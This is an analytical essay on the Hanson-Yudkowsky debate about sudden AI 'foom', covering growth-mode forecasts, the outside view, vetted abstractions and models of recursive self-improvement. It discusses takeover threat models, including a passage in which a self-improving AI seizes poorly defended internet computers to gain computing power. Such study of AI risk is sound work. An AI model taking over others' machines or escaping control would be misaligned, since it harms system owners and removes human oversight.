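# Robin Hanson's critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky's style of argument about AI

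## The question of a sudden AI takeoff and how Hanson forecasts

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed in public since 2008 about how advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and what sort of argument could settle the matter. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who, according to his biography at Reason magazine, worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky is a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, and writes mainly about the danger from machines smarter than people. In late 2008 the two argued for weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. MIRI published the posts and a transcript of a 2011 live debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

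Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree most about "foom", a scenario in which one initially insignificant AI improves itself so quickly that it can overpower everyone else. In November 2008 Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's argument for it, as he understood it. A program can rewrite all of its own code and redesign its own hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself also gets better at improving itself, so its growth speeds up. Whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. A single computer might therefore go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky credited the underlying idea to I. J. Good, who had written of an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's concern has not eased since. In *The Problem*, a statement he co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues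 (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's.

In "Setting the Stage", a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI (one written by programmers rather than copied from a human brain) would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%, though Yudkowsky had not offered that figure himself.

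Hanson also listed many points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. Both thought that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it already deserved attention. Both thought it would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress to date did not strongly suggest it would come in the next few decades. They agreed that hand-coding and brain copying were both feasible, that somebody should be working out how to make such machines "friendly", and that it is better to ignore the many silly things people say on the subject than to believe the opposite. On method, they agreed that mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogy, and that long-run historical trends are suggestive of the future, but not strongly. Hanson traced the gap between 1% and 10% to the concepts each man used, since he relied on those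 of economists who study growth and Yudkowsky relied largely on his own.

### Forecasting from past cases

Five months before the debate, Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, borrowed a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A forecaster who takes the inside view considers the details of the case, such as the plan, the obstacles and the steps by which things might unfold. One who takes the outside view sets those details aside and uses statistics from similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class.

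The usual example of the difference between the inside and outside views is a project with a deadline. In the version given in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply to Hanson by a blogger on Yudkowsky's side, you will finish in a month by the inside view and in a year by the outside view. The planner who says "a month" may have thought carefully about every step, but each step can go wrong in ways nobody listed, and the record of finished projects already includes such delays. Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a future "singularity" (a drastic break with past trends) was in the same position as that planner.

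A project planner can look at many earlier projects, but it is less clear what counts as an earlier case of machine minds arriving. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called the resulting argument over which cases to use "reference class tennis". One commenter had put the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had an alleged success rate of 0%, and dismissed it. Hanson put it with the rise of farming and industry, and forecast something enormous. Both were taking the outside view. The method is only as good as the class chosen, so this section examines Hanson's in some detail.

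### The growth modes

His class is the set of times when growth itself sped up. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits curves to estimates of total world output over two million years. It divides that history into a few long periods, or growth modes, in each of which output doubled at a roughly steady rate. For the time before humans, it uses the size of the largest animal brains in place of output. The table combines the round dates from his 2008 post with the doubling times from the paper.

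| Growth mode | Start | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 600 million years ago | 34 million years | none |
| Humans (hunting) | about 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | 909 years | about 245 times |
| Industry | about 200 years ago | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

Hanson forecasts that if another transition speeds up growth by as much as one of the last three did, the economy's next doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He gets this range by dividing the 6.3-year doubling time, about 329 weeks, by each of the three earlier speed-ups. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow more than sixty million times larger in a year.

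The 6.3-year doubling time is much shorter than the roughly 15 years the world economy took to double when Hanson wrote. The difference comes from how his preferred model blends an old growth mode with a new one. If the old mode alone would produce *x* and the new one *y*, total output is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). With *a* = 1, the two outputs add. A large *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and an *a* near zero makes the transition very slow. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming. In this model, the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition, and its doubling time was falling toward 6.3 years.

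The forecast of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" is less reliable than its precision suggests, because much of how short it is comes from a choice between two curves that fit the past about equally well. The same paper also presents a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, with the same number of free parameters and nearly the same average error (1.8% against 1.7%). That model gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up recurs. When Hanson (1998) first announced the idea on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his range was one month to four years.

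Hanson also tested the models by using only data up to 1900 to forecast how much world output would grow by 2000. The plain sum gave a factor of 35, and the actual factor was 37. His preferred model gave 22 because it dated the industrial takeover to about 2060 instead of 2020, though its estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years against 6.3). Hanson concluded that such models are less reliable on timing than on growth rates. That is a fair conclusion, but the test covers a century within a single growth mode, so it cannot show that the model would have predicted a new one.

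The old data are also thin. The hunting figure assumes that the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every quarter of a million years if growth was steady. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later published its own study of long-run growth, credits Hanson as the first to look at output instead of population over such a long period, and describes the ancient numbers as rough ideas formed from the available evidence. There are only three speed-ups to learn from, and one of them starts from brain size.

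Hanson's best-known version of the forecast, a doubling time of "a week to a month", appeared in both his June 2008 post and *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for IEEE Spectrum. But the article's own figures, a 15-year doubling time and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, give a range of three weeks to three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from the paper's 6.3 years. In his 2023 restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson says "every few months or faster", which fits the 15-year figure.

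Hanson estimated when the next transition would come by counting how many times the economy had doubled in each era. The hunting economy doubled about nine times before farming replaced it, the farming economy doubled seven times, and the industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008. By that count, a transition was overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the next transition should come by around 2075.

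Hanson was not confident in this forecast. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, Hanson gave a probability of 1/4 to 1/2 that it would not continue roughly as it had. The magazine article opens with Hanson saying he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold and that his last draft had said only that one "may" follow. He still gave at least even odds to the most dramatic economic change in history, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would be doing the growing.

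### Why the whole economy and not one machine

Hanson's series tracks doublings in the output of the whole world, at least since humans appeared. He thought this scale mattered because large systems improve smoothly. Most gains are small and come from the people who build and use things. A tractor, for example, has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one makes the tractor only slightly better. The world economy is the largest system of all, so it improves most smoothly, and an innovation has to affect nearly everything at once to change its growth rate.

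Hanson's candidate was a replacement for human labor, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. He expected it to come from whole-brain emulations, which he calls "ems" and which are computer copies of particular human brains. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record each part of each neuron, model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. In 2008 he guessed that ems were two to six decades away and would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. The first em might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth might cost only thousands.

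Hanson thought ems, or emulated human brains, could produce very rapid growth without being smarter than the people they were copied from. Firms could make workers as fast as they made computers, the cost of a worker would fall as computing got cheaper, and the resulting demand would speed up progress in computing. His scenario therefore does not require a machine that redesigns its own mind, as Yudkowsky's does.

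Hanson also used the series to argue against a lone winner. Early adopters of each new mode gained on everyone else, but by his reading they gained less each time. He offered three possible reasons. First, fewer generations now fit into one doubling of the economy, so a head start has less time to compound. Second, people can copy each other's insights, whereas animals with better brains could only displace the others. Third, economies have become entangled. Britain began the industrial revolution without gaining much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole pulled further ahead of outsiders. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

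The reason about copying is the one I would expect a critic to go for, and a commenter under the post did.

The commenter wrote that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret because rivals can see them and work out how they function. A company that keeps its AI's code on its own server gives rivals much less to copy. Hanson's trend toward leakier information holds for AI only if AI projects also leak information.

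### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary business plan for UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them repeatedly, keep the main gains to itself, and suddenly expand once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson granted that tools do improve each other in bursts, but said that these bursts usually run out quickly and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

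The next day Hanson named Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, as the person who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He then led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson noted that Engelbart never said his team might take over the world. But if a small group with a big head start could ever pull far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team seemed the most likely to do it.

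Engelbart's team displaced nobody. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. On 15 November, Hanson explained this by arguing that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed some key insight, and he thought even a look at modern software would not have helped him much. Hanson then asked why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable, it is reasonable to fear a small team of AI minds that does the same thing.

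Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weakly recursive, meaning that too little of each improvement went into making the next one. He compared it to running an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the extra speed lets it find a little more, for a total of 24%, then 24.8%, but the total never passes 25%. A mouse and a word processor help a person type up ideas, but they do not improve the brain that produces the ideas. If every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, Yudkowsky wrote, "we would have had a situation on our hands". The team also depended on technical progress made elsewhere, which it could not speed up. If it made only 1% of the progress it used, a 50% gain in its own productivity would add only 0.5% to that progress.

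Unsatisfied, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computer tools make an office worker only 10% more productive. He also asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to the mind's own design recursive, when people have many times learned to change things they once had to take as given, each time widening what they could improve next. Yudkowsky replied to the first point that office work is irrelevant, because what counts is productivity that goes into making still better tools.

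Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart, and he was explaining a failure that everyone already knew about. Hanson's case has a similar weakness, because Engelbart's failure fits both men's explanations. Hanson expected Engelbart to fail because tools need a whole community, while Yudkowsky expected it because the tools did not change the toolmaker's brain.

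## 2008: the dispute over untested concepts

Yudkowsky (2008) explained in *The Weak Inside View*, posted on 18 November, why he would not forecast AI from past growth curves. In a post the same day, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky instead relied on abstractions he had worked out himself (concepts that ignore some details so that different things can be compared). Few other analysts had adopted them, Hanson wrote, and nobody had proven them by applying them to many different events. He allowed that Yudkowsky might yet persuade him of their value, but said that until then it was up to Yudkowsky to show how they led to a single, suddenly superpowerful AI. When Yudkowsky pointed out that the idea was not originally his, Hanson replied that the earlier versions were hand-wavy compared with the detail economists usually work out when they argue about growth.

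The main concept at issue was optimization power, which Yudkowsky had introduced that June in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. It measures how small a target a mind can hit in a large space of possibilities. If you jumble the parts of a car at random, you will almost never get anything that travels, so whoever designed the car hit a very small target. Natural selection also hits a small target when it produces a cat, but the process itself hardly changes as it improves cats. The human brain likewise hardly changes as people improve their sciences. An AI that could rewrite its whole design would have no such fixed part, so Yudkowsky saw no reason why its growth should keep to economic doubling times of a month.

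### Testing near and applying far

Hanson did not object to abstraction itself. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* he described several ways to think about a hammer. To calculate how hard it hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy lost in recoil. To know that you shouldn't hold it up in a lightning storm, you need only know that it is long and conducts electricity. If you want to decorate a wall with it, its texture and color matter. A mask with the same texture and color is a good guide to how the hammer will look on the wall, but a poor one to how hard it is to carry around.

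Yudkowsky had been calling some comparisons "deep" and others "surface". Hanson answered that a comparison is good or bad only for a given purpose. He claimed that the useful concepts for forecasting machine minds came from academic studies of innovation and growth, and that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar events under those concepts.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson explained why he trusted economists' concepts. As Hanson understood it, Yudkowsky's scenario was about a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depends on what it knows, and whose growth suddenly speeds up because growth feeds back into itself more strongly. Economists had studied other systems of that kind, and thousands of researchers had tried out their concepts on them over decades. Hanson called concepts with such a record "vetted". He meant something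 weaker than "verified", and later in the debate he complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing against the stronger claim.

On 3 December, in *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson turned the complaint into a rule that a concept should prove useful on familiar cases before anyone applies it to unfamiliar ones. New theories are very easy to make up, he argued, and we can tell the useful ones from the rest only where we already know a lot. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast topics in the distant future. He said yes, but advised testing the markets first on many similar forecasts that come due soon, with rival methods for comparison. Likewise, someone with a new theory of how Einstein reached his insights should try it on ordinary insights first, because there are few Einsteins and we know little about them.

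In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post, Hanson calls the use of unvetted concepts his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests vetting a concept by collecting examples and checking which claims hold for them. Where two related concepts cover the same cases, one can also check whether they lead to the same inferences. He admits that there is no general recipe and that academic fields each have their own tests. A commenter objected that respected communities had taught bad medicine and bad physics for centuries, and that only experiments and proofs had corrected them. The objection doesn't refute Hanson's rule, but it shows that the rule contains two standards, approval by a community and success on known cases, and that a concept can meet one without the other.

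### Yudkowsky's case for reasoning about causes

Yudkowsky agreed that past cases are often the best guide, and *The Weak Inside View* distinguishes three kinds of problem. Where we can predict each part precisely, we can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before, as engineers did for the first moon rocket. Where a problem has causes similar to those of many earlier ones, and people tend to be too optimistic, the outside view, which predicts from past cases, does better. But when something is new and the underlying causes have changed, he thought neither method works, and people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. He thought the best we can do then is reason about the causes and draw loose conclusions about which direction things will go, only where nearly all the support is on one side. He called this the "weak inside view".

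Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the trend of exponential growth in computing power. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended the curve to 2015. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it well past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Human engineers, who all thought at the same speed, produced that trend. If minds a million times faster took over the research, the process behind the trend would change and the old curve would no longer apply. Yudkowsky would not say how much progress would speed up or whether it would still be exponential, only that it should go faster and that he would be "downright indignant" if it went slower.

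Yudkowsky's Moore's Law example is a good argument against extending a trend blindly, and its conclusion is modest enough that Hanson could accept it. Hanson himself forecasts that the whole economy will speed up a hundredfold or more once machines replace human labor. Yudkowsky needs further arguments to get from faster progress to one machine that overpowers everyone.

Yudkowsky had himself raised the question of who decides that a case is new in *The Outside View's Domain*, an earlier dialogue. One speaker argues that analogies weaken with distance. If you have watched many people sleep, you can guess how long the next person will sleep, but you should be less sure about a cat. The other asks whether every manager of a late software project won't now say it differs from other projects as much as a cat does from a human. The first replies, "Then they are fools and nothing can be done about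 it". That leaves the forecaster to judge when the exemption applies. Yudkowsky also wondered about the track record of such clashes between trend-followers and people reasoning about causes, but he could not think of a case.

Two days later, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky criticized Hanson's hammer examples. He described two ways to predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock. One is to observe that other people who drank it died. The other is to work out, from his biochemistry, what the poison does to the junction of nerve and muscle, which is possible without having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's examples mostly relied on the second kind of reasoning. Hanson had judged the burden of carrying a hammer by its volume and mass but left out its shape, which clearly matters to anyone who pictures fitting a thin ten-foot pin into a toolkit. Yudkowsky concluded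 that we choose relevant features, and likewise reference classes, by imagining causes at work. He wrote that to put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

Hanson answered that everything is new to us at some point, and that we always understand new things with concepts collected from old ones. He said his list of transitions was not arbitrary, because it came from the growth literature. But this does not refute Yudkowsky's point. The growth literature can show that farming and industry are alike as changes in growth rate. Whether that likeness is what matters for machine minds is a further judgment about causes, which decades of work on human economies cannot settle. A commenter replied that Hanson's idea of a "singularity" might be very broad, but so was Yudkowsky's idea of an "optimization process".

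In a comment on *Test Near, Apply Far*, Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested only on what had happened so far, would have let someone watching the Earth before humans existed foresee human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some such observers might well have lacked enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

Neither man could show that his method would have predicted the biggest surprises in the record. Hanson grants that his rule might have given no useful warning of the arrival of humans, a significant concession because that event is part of his own series. Two weeks earlier, in *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky had argued that no trend up to then could have revealed that the first self-copying molecule was coming, and that one would have had to work through the causes. But he did not claim that his weak inside view would have let him predict it without hindsight. He thought he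 might have seen that copying was a new reason for things to become common, but would then have expected it to stop at the walls of the tidal pool.

### The test against the history of growth

They did once try to check Yudkowsky's theory against the past. Hanson started it in June 2008 with *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, and Yudkowsky gave his full answer in November. Hanson read the theory as a ranking of innovations by how deep they go:

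- A new kind of optimizer should matter most. Natural selection was one and human brains with culture were another, and a full AI would be the next.
- Changes to how an existing optimizer works should come second, such as cells and sex in biology, or writing and science among humans.
- Everything else should matter less.

If so, Hanson argued, the largest jumps in growth should occur where the theory predicts them. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record of early life, dated in billions of years ago: the first cells (3.8), thread-like bacteria (3.5), single cells with a nucleus (1.8), sexual reproduction in such cells (1.1) and many-celled animals (0.6). Perhaps two of the five belonged in the theory's second rank and none in its first. He granted that the record was poor and concluded only that it gave the ranking no strong support.

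Hanson thought the human data were better. By his estimates, humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas the theory seemed to imply that the first increase was far larger than the other two. He also thought the theory had the causes wrong. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson thought people took up farming once they had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and he guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which first needed a large and dense economy. He concluded that an AI might be fully able to rewrite itself and still lack the wisdom to do it usefully.

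Yudkowsky felt "overinterpreted". It hadn't occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. When he did include it, he put it before writing and said it mattered because it fed perhaps a hundred times as many people, who could then invent more between them. Hanson asked why, if deep changes had not caused past speed-ups, anyone should expect a deep change to cause a future one.

In his November reply, *Observing Optimization*, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had measured the wrong thing. Hanson was counting people and goods, but Yudkowsky's theory was about how fast a process finds better designs. A design can improve while the population shrinks. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. If the supply of rabbits is limited, the new wolves replace the old ones and the total number of wolves falls. Better weapons can also shrink a human population. To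 see what sex did for evolution, Yudkowsky would look at how quickly a useful new trait replaces an old one after conditions change, or at how much complexity a species can maintain. In *Life's Story Continues*, he also denied that he had ever ranked innovations by depth alone. He argued that a shallow one can have a huge effect if it opens the way to many others, and that deep ones are rare, partly because evolution keeps only what helps within a generation or two.

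Hanson then wrote that if Yudkowsky couldn't usefully connect his concepts to history, he hoped there were other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that how closely concepts must fit data depends on how much they have to support. He argued that you need a close fit to predict a doubling time, but not to predict that nobody will find fossil rabbits in rocks older than the first animals.

The wolf example does show that Hanson's test fails to refute the theory. A headcount is a bad measure of how good a design is, and it can neither confirm nor refute a theory of search. Yudkowsky also named things that biologists could in principle measure, and suggested that one of his guesses, about how evolution speeds up with population size, could be tested in a laboratory.

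But if a shallow innovation can cause a large jump in growth and a deep one can cause no visible jump, the known history of growth can't be evidence for or against the theory. Yudkowsky offered no measurements of search speed across the disputed transitions. Foom is also itself a claim about output, since an AI that quickly finds better designs can't overpower anyone until it turns them into power in the world. Yudkowsky explained the missing correlation by saying that knowledge becomes power only at the end of a long chain with many complications. If that chain is too complicated to follow for wolves and farmers, he needs a reason to expect it to be short and dependable for an AI. His reason was that the gap in ability would be so large that the complications wouldn't matter, as with the rabbits. But he and Hanson disagreed about whether a sudden takeoff is as easy to predict as the outcome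 for the rabbits.

### Minds as closed boxes

By 8 December both men were tired of the exchange. Yudkowsky's main complaint, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, was that Hanson filled his forecasts with "little black boxes" that behave like people. In those forecasts, he argued, the boxes are cheaper and more numerous than people, but nobody opens one to enlarge the brain, redesign its software or even run it faster.

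Yudkowsky thought that what happens inside the boxes would dominate the future. Human neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics would allow a brain to run a million times faster. He also argued that having more minds cannot make up for having better ones. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred researchers do in a hundred years, though the total labor is the same. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees together are not equal to one person. Yudkowsky granted that untested concepts often fail. But he argued that if Hanson ruled out every claim about redesigned minds as untested, they would have nothing left to discuss, and the forecast would leave out what mattered most.

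Hanson replied that he had written explicitly about communities of sped-up ems, or brain emulations, and that any model fit for forecasting the world must leave out detail. The next day, in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, he added that people usually complain that the agents in economic models are too unlike humans. In simple models, the agents know everything, live forever, want only material things and never make a mental mistake. Hanson wrote that an economist often could not tell whether they were humans or AIs, and that one could extend the models to let AIs copy themselves, run at different speeds, or buy and sell parts of their minds. Yudkowsky said that this still left out an AI that expands its own brain and redesigns itself. Hanson answered that better mind parts already covered such changes, and that how easily someone can improve the parts, and how much each improvement adds, was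 "exactly the debate we've been having".

I think Hanson's answer gives away more than he intended.

It shows that economic models can include improvements to minds. But the growth literature could not supply the size of those improvements, since all the minds in its data were human. So Hanson had no vetted estimate of the quantity that decides the dispute either. He had a long record of improvements in other products, which mostly come in small steps, and he presumed that mind parts would be similar.

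Yudkowsky also asked what rules he was being judged by. He wanted professional growth researchers to tell him which parts of a model they considered vetted, and on what evidence, though he warned that he might not trust them on nonhuman minds. Hanson suggested a colleague who worked on intelligence and growth, and offered to pass on the colleague's reaction to one of Yudkowsky's posts. Yudkowsky agreed. Meanwhile, he had begun to suspect that Hanson applied the standard more strictly to Yudkowsky's models than to his own.

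### "What Core Argument?"

Readers kept asking Hanson to return to the core of Yudkowsky's case. On 10 December he replied, in *What Core Argument?*, that there was "just not much there". He understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that a single AI would grow within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant growth of twenty orders of magnitude, which he put at sixty doublings. It is closer to 66, or one doubling every two and a half hours for a week.

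He explained in the comments where the figure of twenty orders of magnitude came from. He was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. There are nearly ten billion people, so an AI able to overpower them all must be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and it presumably starts out far less capable than one person. The other ten orders of magnitude rest on the weak assumption that the AI begins at around a ten-billionth of a human's capacity.

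Hanson said that hardly any AI researcher or growth economist would expect growth so fast over such a wide range, and that the usual historical comparisons did not suggest it. Yudkowsky preferred comparisons with the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept those two.

Yudkowsky had partly answered this in November. He compared self-improving AI to the dawn of life only to convey how large an event it would be, and said that one could not extrapolate from the earlier event to the later one. But he picked those events over farming and industry because each began a new kind of optimization, a reason that relies on the concept Hanson wanted tested. Each man chose his past cases using concepts he already trusted, so neither list could persuade someone who didn't share those concepts.

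Yudkowsky said that Hanson had misunderstood his timescale. He expected it to take "some number of years" to bring an AI to a critical point. From there it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude, or roughly 7 to 20 doublings, before it had nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), and by more after that. He doubted that it would improve by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, except perhaps at the very end. The day before, however, Yudkowsky himself had argued that an AI that fooms at all would probably do it in less than a week or more than a century, though he called that a naive version of the story.

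Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* on 11 December that his core argument did not depend on the foom taking a week, and that it would work as well if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of".

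## 2008 to 2022: growth models and the first evidence from deep learning

In early December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also used equations in their argument. Yudkowsky started from compound interest. If you own a bond and spend the payments, your total earnings rise in a straight line, but they grow exponentially if you use the payments to buy more bonds. He thought an AI that rewrote its own way of thinking would change the curve of progress in the same way, because its output would go back into the mind that produced it.

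### Fizzle or explode

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from 2 December, Yudkowsky argued that such a system's improvements should either stop leading to further improvements, so that its progress stalls, or feed on each other, so that its abilities grow explosively. He thought a gentle rise very unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate through every change of hardware and method.

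Yudkowsky also described how a slow AI might suddenly become a fast one. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the changes it plans. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many legally. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but every later improvement would also run on all the new machines. He compared this to piling up uranium, where the neutrons behave as before but a big enough pile starts a chain reaction. He thought such jumps made the course of a takeoff impossible to calculate, so he predicted only that a takeoff would happen.

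Hanson answered two days later in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. He imagined a company that has studied many models of demand for its product. An investor would lose most of a million dollars in the slow models and soon make billions in the fast ones, so the company calls itself a great investment even if the fast models have only a 0.1% chance of being true. But very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Fast growth may occur in half of a set of models and still almost never happen in reality. Hanson wrote that nations and species also have complicated feedbacks, yet few ever grow a thousandfold.

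Growth theory already had many feedback loops like Yudkowsky's. For example, cheaper transport lets an economy specialize more, and a more specialized economy gets better at making transport cheaper. Hanson said that dozens of factors usually change together and form several such loops, but the result is usually plain exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off, but argued that no universal law prevented one from doing so, since Microsoft and Google had found enormous demand. He attributed diminishing returns in human economies to bad incentives, unwieldy organizations, regulation and taxes, which he thought would not plausibly affect a single mind. Hanson thought a more basic cause was that people make the easiest improvements first.

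Hanson has the stronger argument here. "Fizzle or explode" also leaves out many growth curves. If a system improves at a rate proportional to the square root of its ability, its ability grows as the square of time, so growth neither stops nor explodes. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant human timescales, on which an AI would look either stuck or impossibly fast. But to show that the range between those speeds is narrow, he would need numbers for how fast an AI improves, and he had just said that nobody could calculate them.

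### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky worked through one simple case in *Sustained Strong Recursion* on 5 December. He warned that it was not at all realistic, and that it dealt only with faster minds when the interesting question was about smarter ones.

Yudkowsky guessed that if computers double in speed every 18 months, the computers on chip engineers' desks have little to do with that rate. A doubling might take 19 months if the engineers had machines from ten years earlier, or 17 if they had machines from ten years later. But if the engineers and everyone else in the economy were brain emulations running on the chips they make, every improvement in the chips would speed up the people who design the next ones.

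The record of Moore's Law fits exponential growth in computer speed equally well whether progress is measured against calendar time or against the time researchers have spent thinking and experimenting. Nobody can tell the two descriptions apart as long as all researchers think at human speed. Yudkowsky preferred the second because research, rather than the passage of time, causes the progress.

Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the total thinking time the researchers have lived through. Measure both in units of about 26 months, which is how long computers take to get *e* (about 2.7) times faster if they double every 18 months. Computer speed is then *e*^*y*. The researchers run on those computers, so their thinking time builds up at the same speed:

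d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

The constant *C* depends on the starting point. If *y* is zero when *t* is zero, *C* equals 1 and the researchers' speed is 1/(1 − *t*). They think twice as fast after 13 months, four times as fast after 19 and a half, and infinitely fast after 26.

Yudkowsky also described the speedup in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 because the researchers now think twice as fast, then 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months. The equation gives a shorter time because the researchers in it speed up continuously instead of waiting for the end of each doubling. He knew that physics forbids infinite speed, and meant the formula to hold only for as long as Moore's Law would have held anyway. If human engineers would have been stuck for ten years, the emulated ones would be stuck for ten years of their own time, which is about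 eight weeks at 64 times human speed.

Hanson objected that the model was "extremely stark" and left out the usual items in even the simplest growth models. A model that includes only two things that speed each other up, and ignores diminishing returns, can produce infinite growth on paper. He wrote that a real foom requires a feedback loop much stronger than whatever works against it.

Yudkowsky's result depends heavily on his assumption that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling instead takes twice as much thinking as the one before, the researchers are also thinking twice as fast, so in the stepwise version every doubling takes 18 months and growth stays exponential. If each takes three times as much thinking as the last, the doublings take 18, 27 and then about 40 months, and progress slows down. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of dependence, and said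 that a loop with poor enough returns could stay stuck for a billion years. So the equation shows what happens if research stays equally hard, but it can't show whether research will get harder.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has many visible flaws. He therefore saw no reason for returns to run out near the human level. He thought the thinking part of science could go at least a thousand times faster simply without red herrings, stubbornness and trips to the bathroom. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without any idea how to make a car, so seeing a flaw in something doesn't require knowing how to build it.

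### The charge of uneven standards

Hanson had built his own model of what happens when machines can do human work ten years earlier, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. At first computers do only the few jobs at which they have the biggest advantage, and human wages rise as computers improve. Eventually they do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson (1998) announced the work on a mailing list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, writing that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more. On his conservative numbers, growth rises from 4.3% a year to about the rate at which computers were improving, 40% a year. The economy would then double about every two years, which is roughly how long the researchers in Yudkowsky's model take to reach infinite speed.

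Yudkowsky read the paper during the debate and complained that it included cheaper minds but not faster ones. Hanson had been rejecting Yudkowsky's concepts as unvetted, so Yudkowsky asked how many new terms someone could add to an old equation before it became unvetted too. He then asked readers to set aside the conclusions and consider only which of the two models past experience supported better. He thought Hanson could at best claim a tie, because Yudkowsky's model added fewer new quantities.

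Hanson replied that growth economists normally start with a single quantity of labor, which covers the number of workers, their hours, their thinking speed and their training. A model that includes only thinking speed implicitly holds the rest fixed, whereas real chip companies trade speed against salary and experience. He added that the thousands of specialists who had spent decades on such models could judge which model was better vetted, but most readers of the blog could not.

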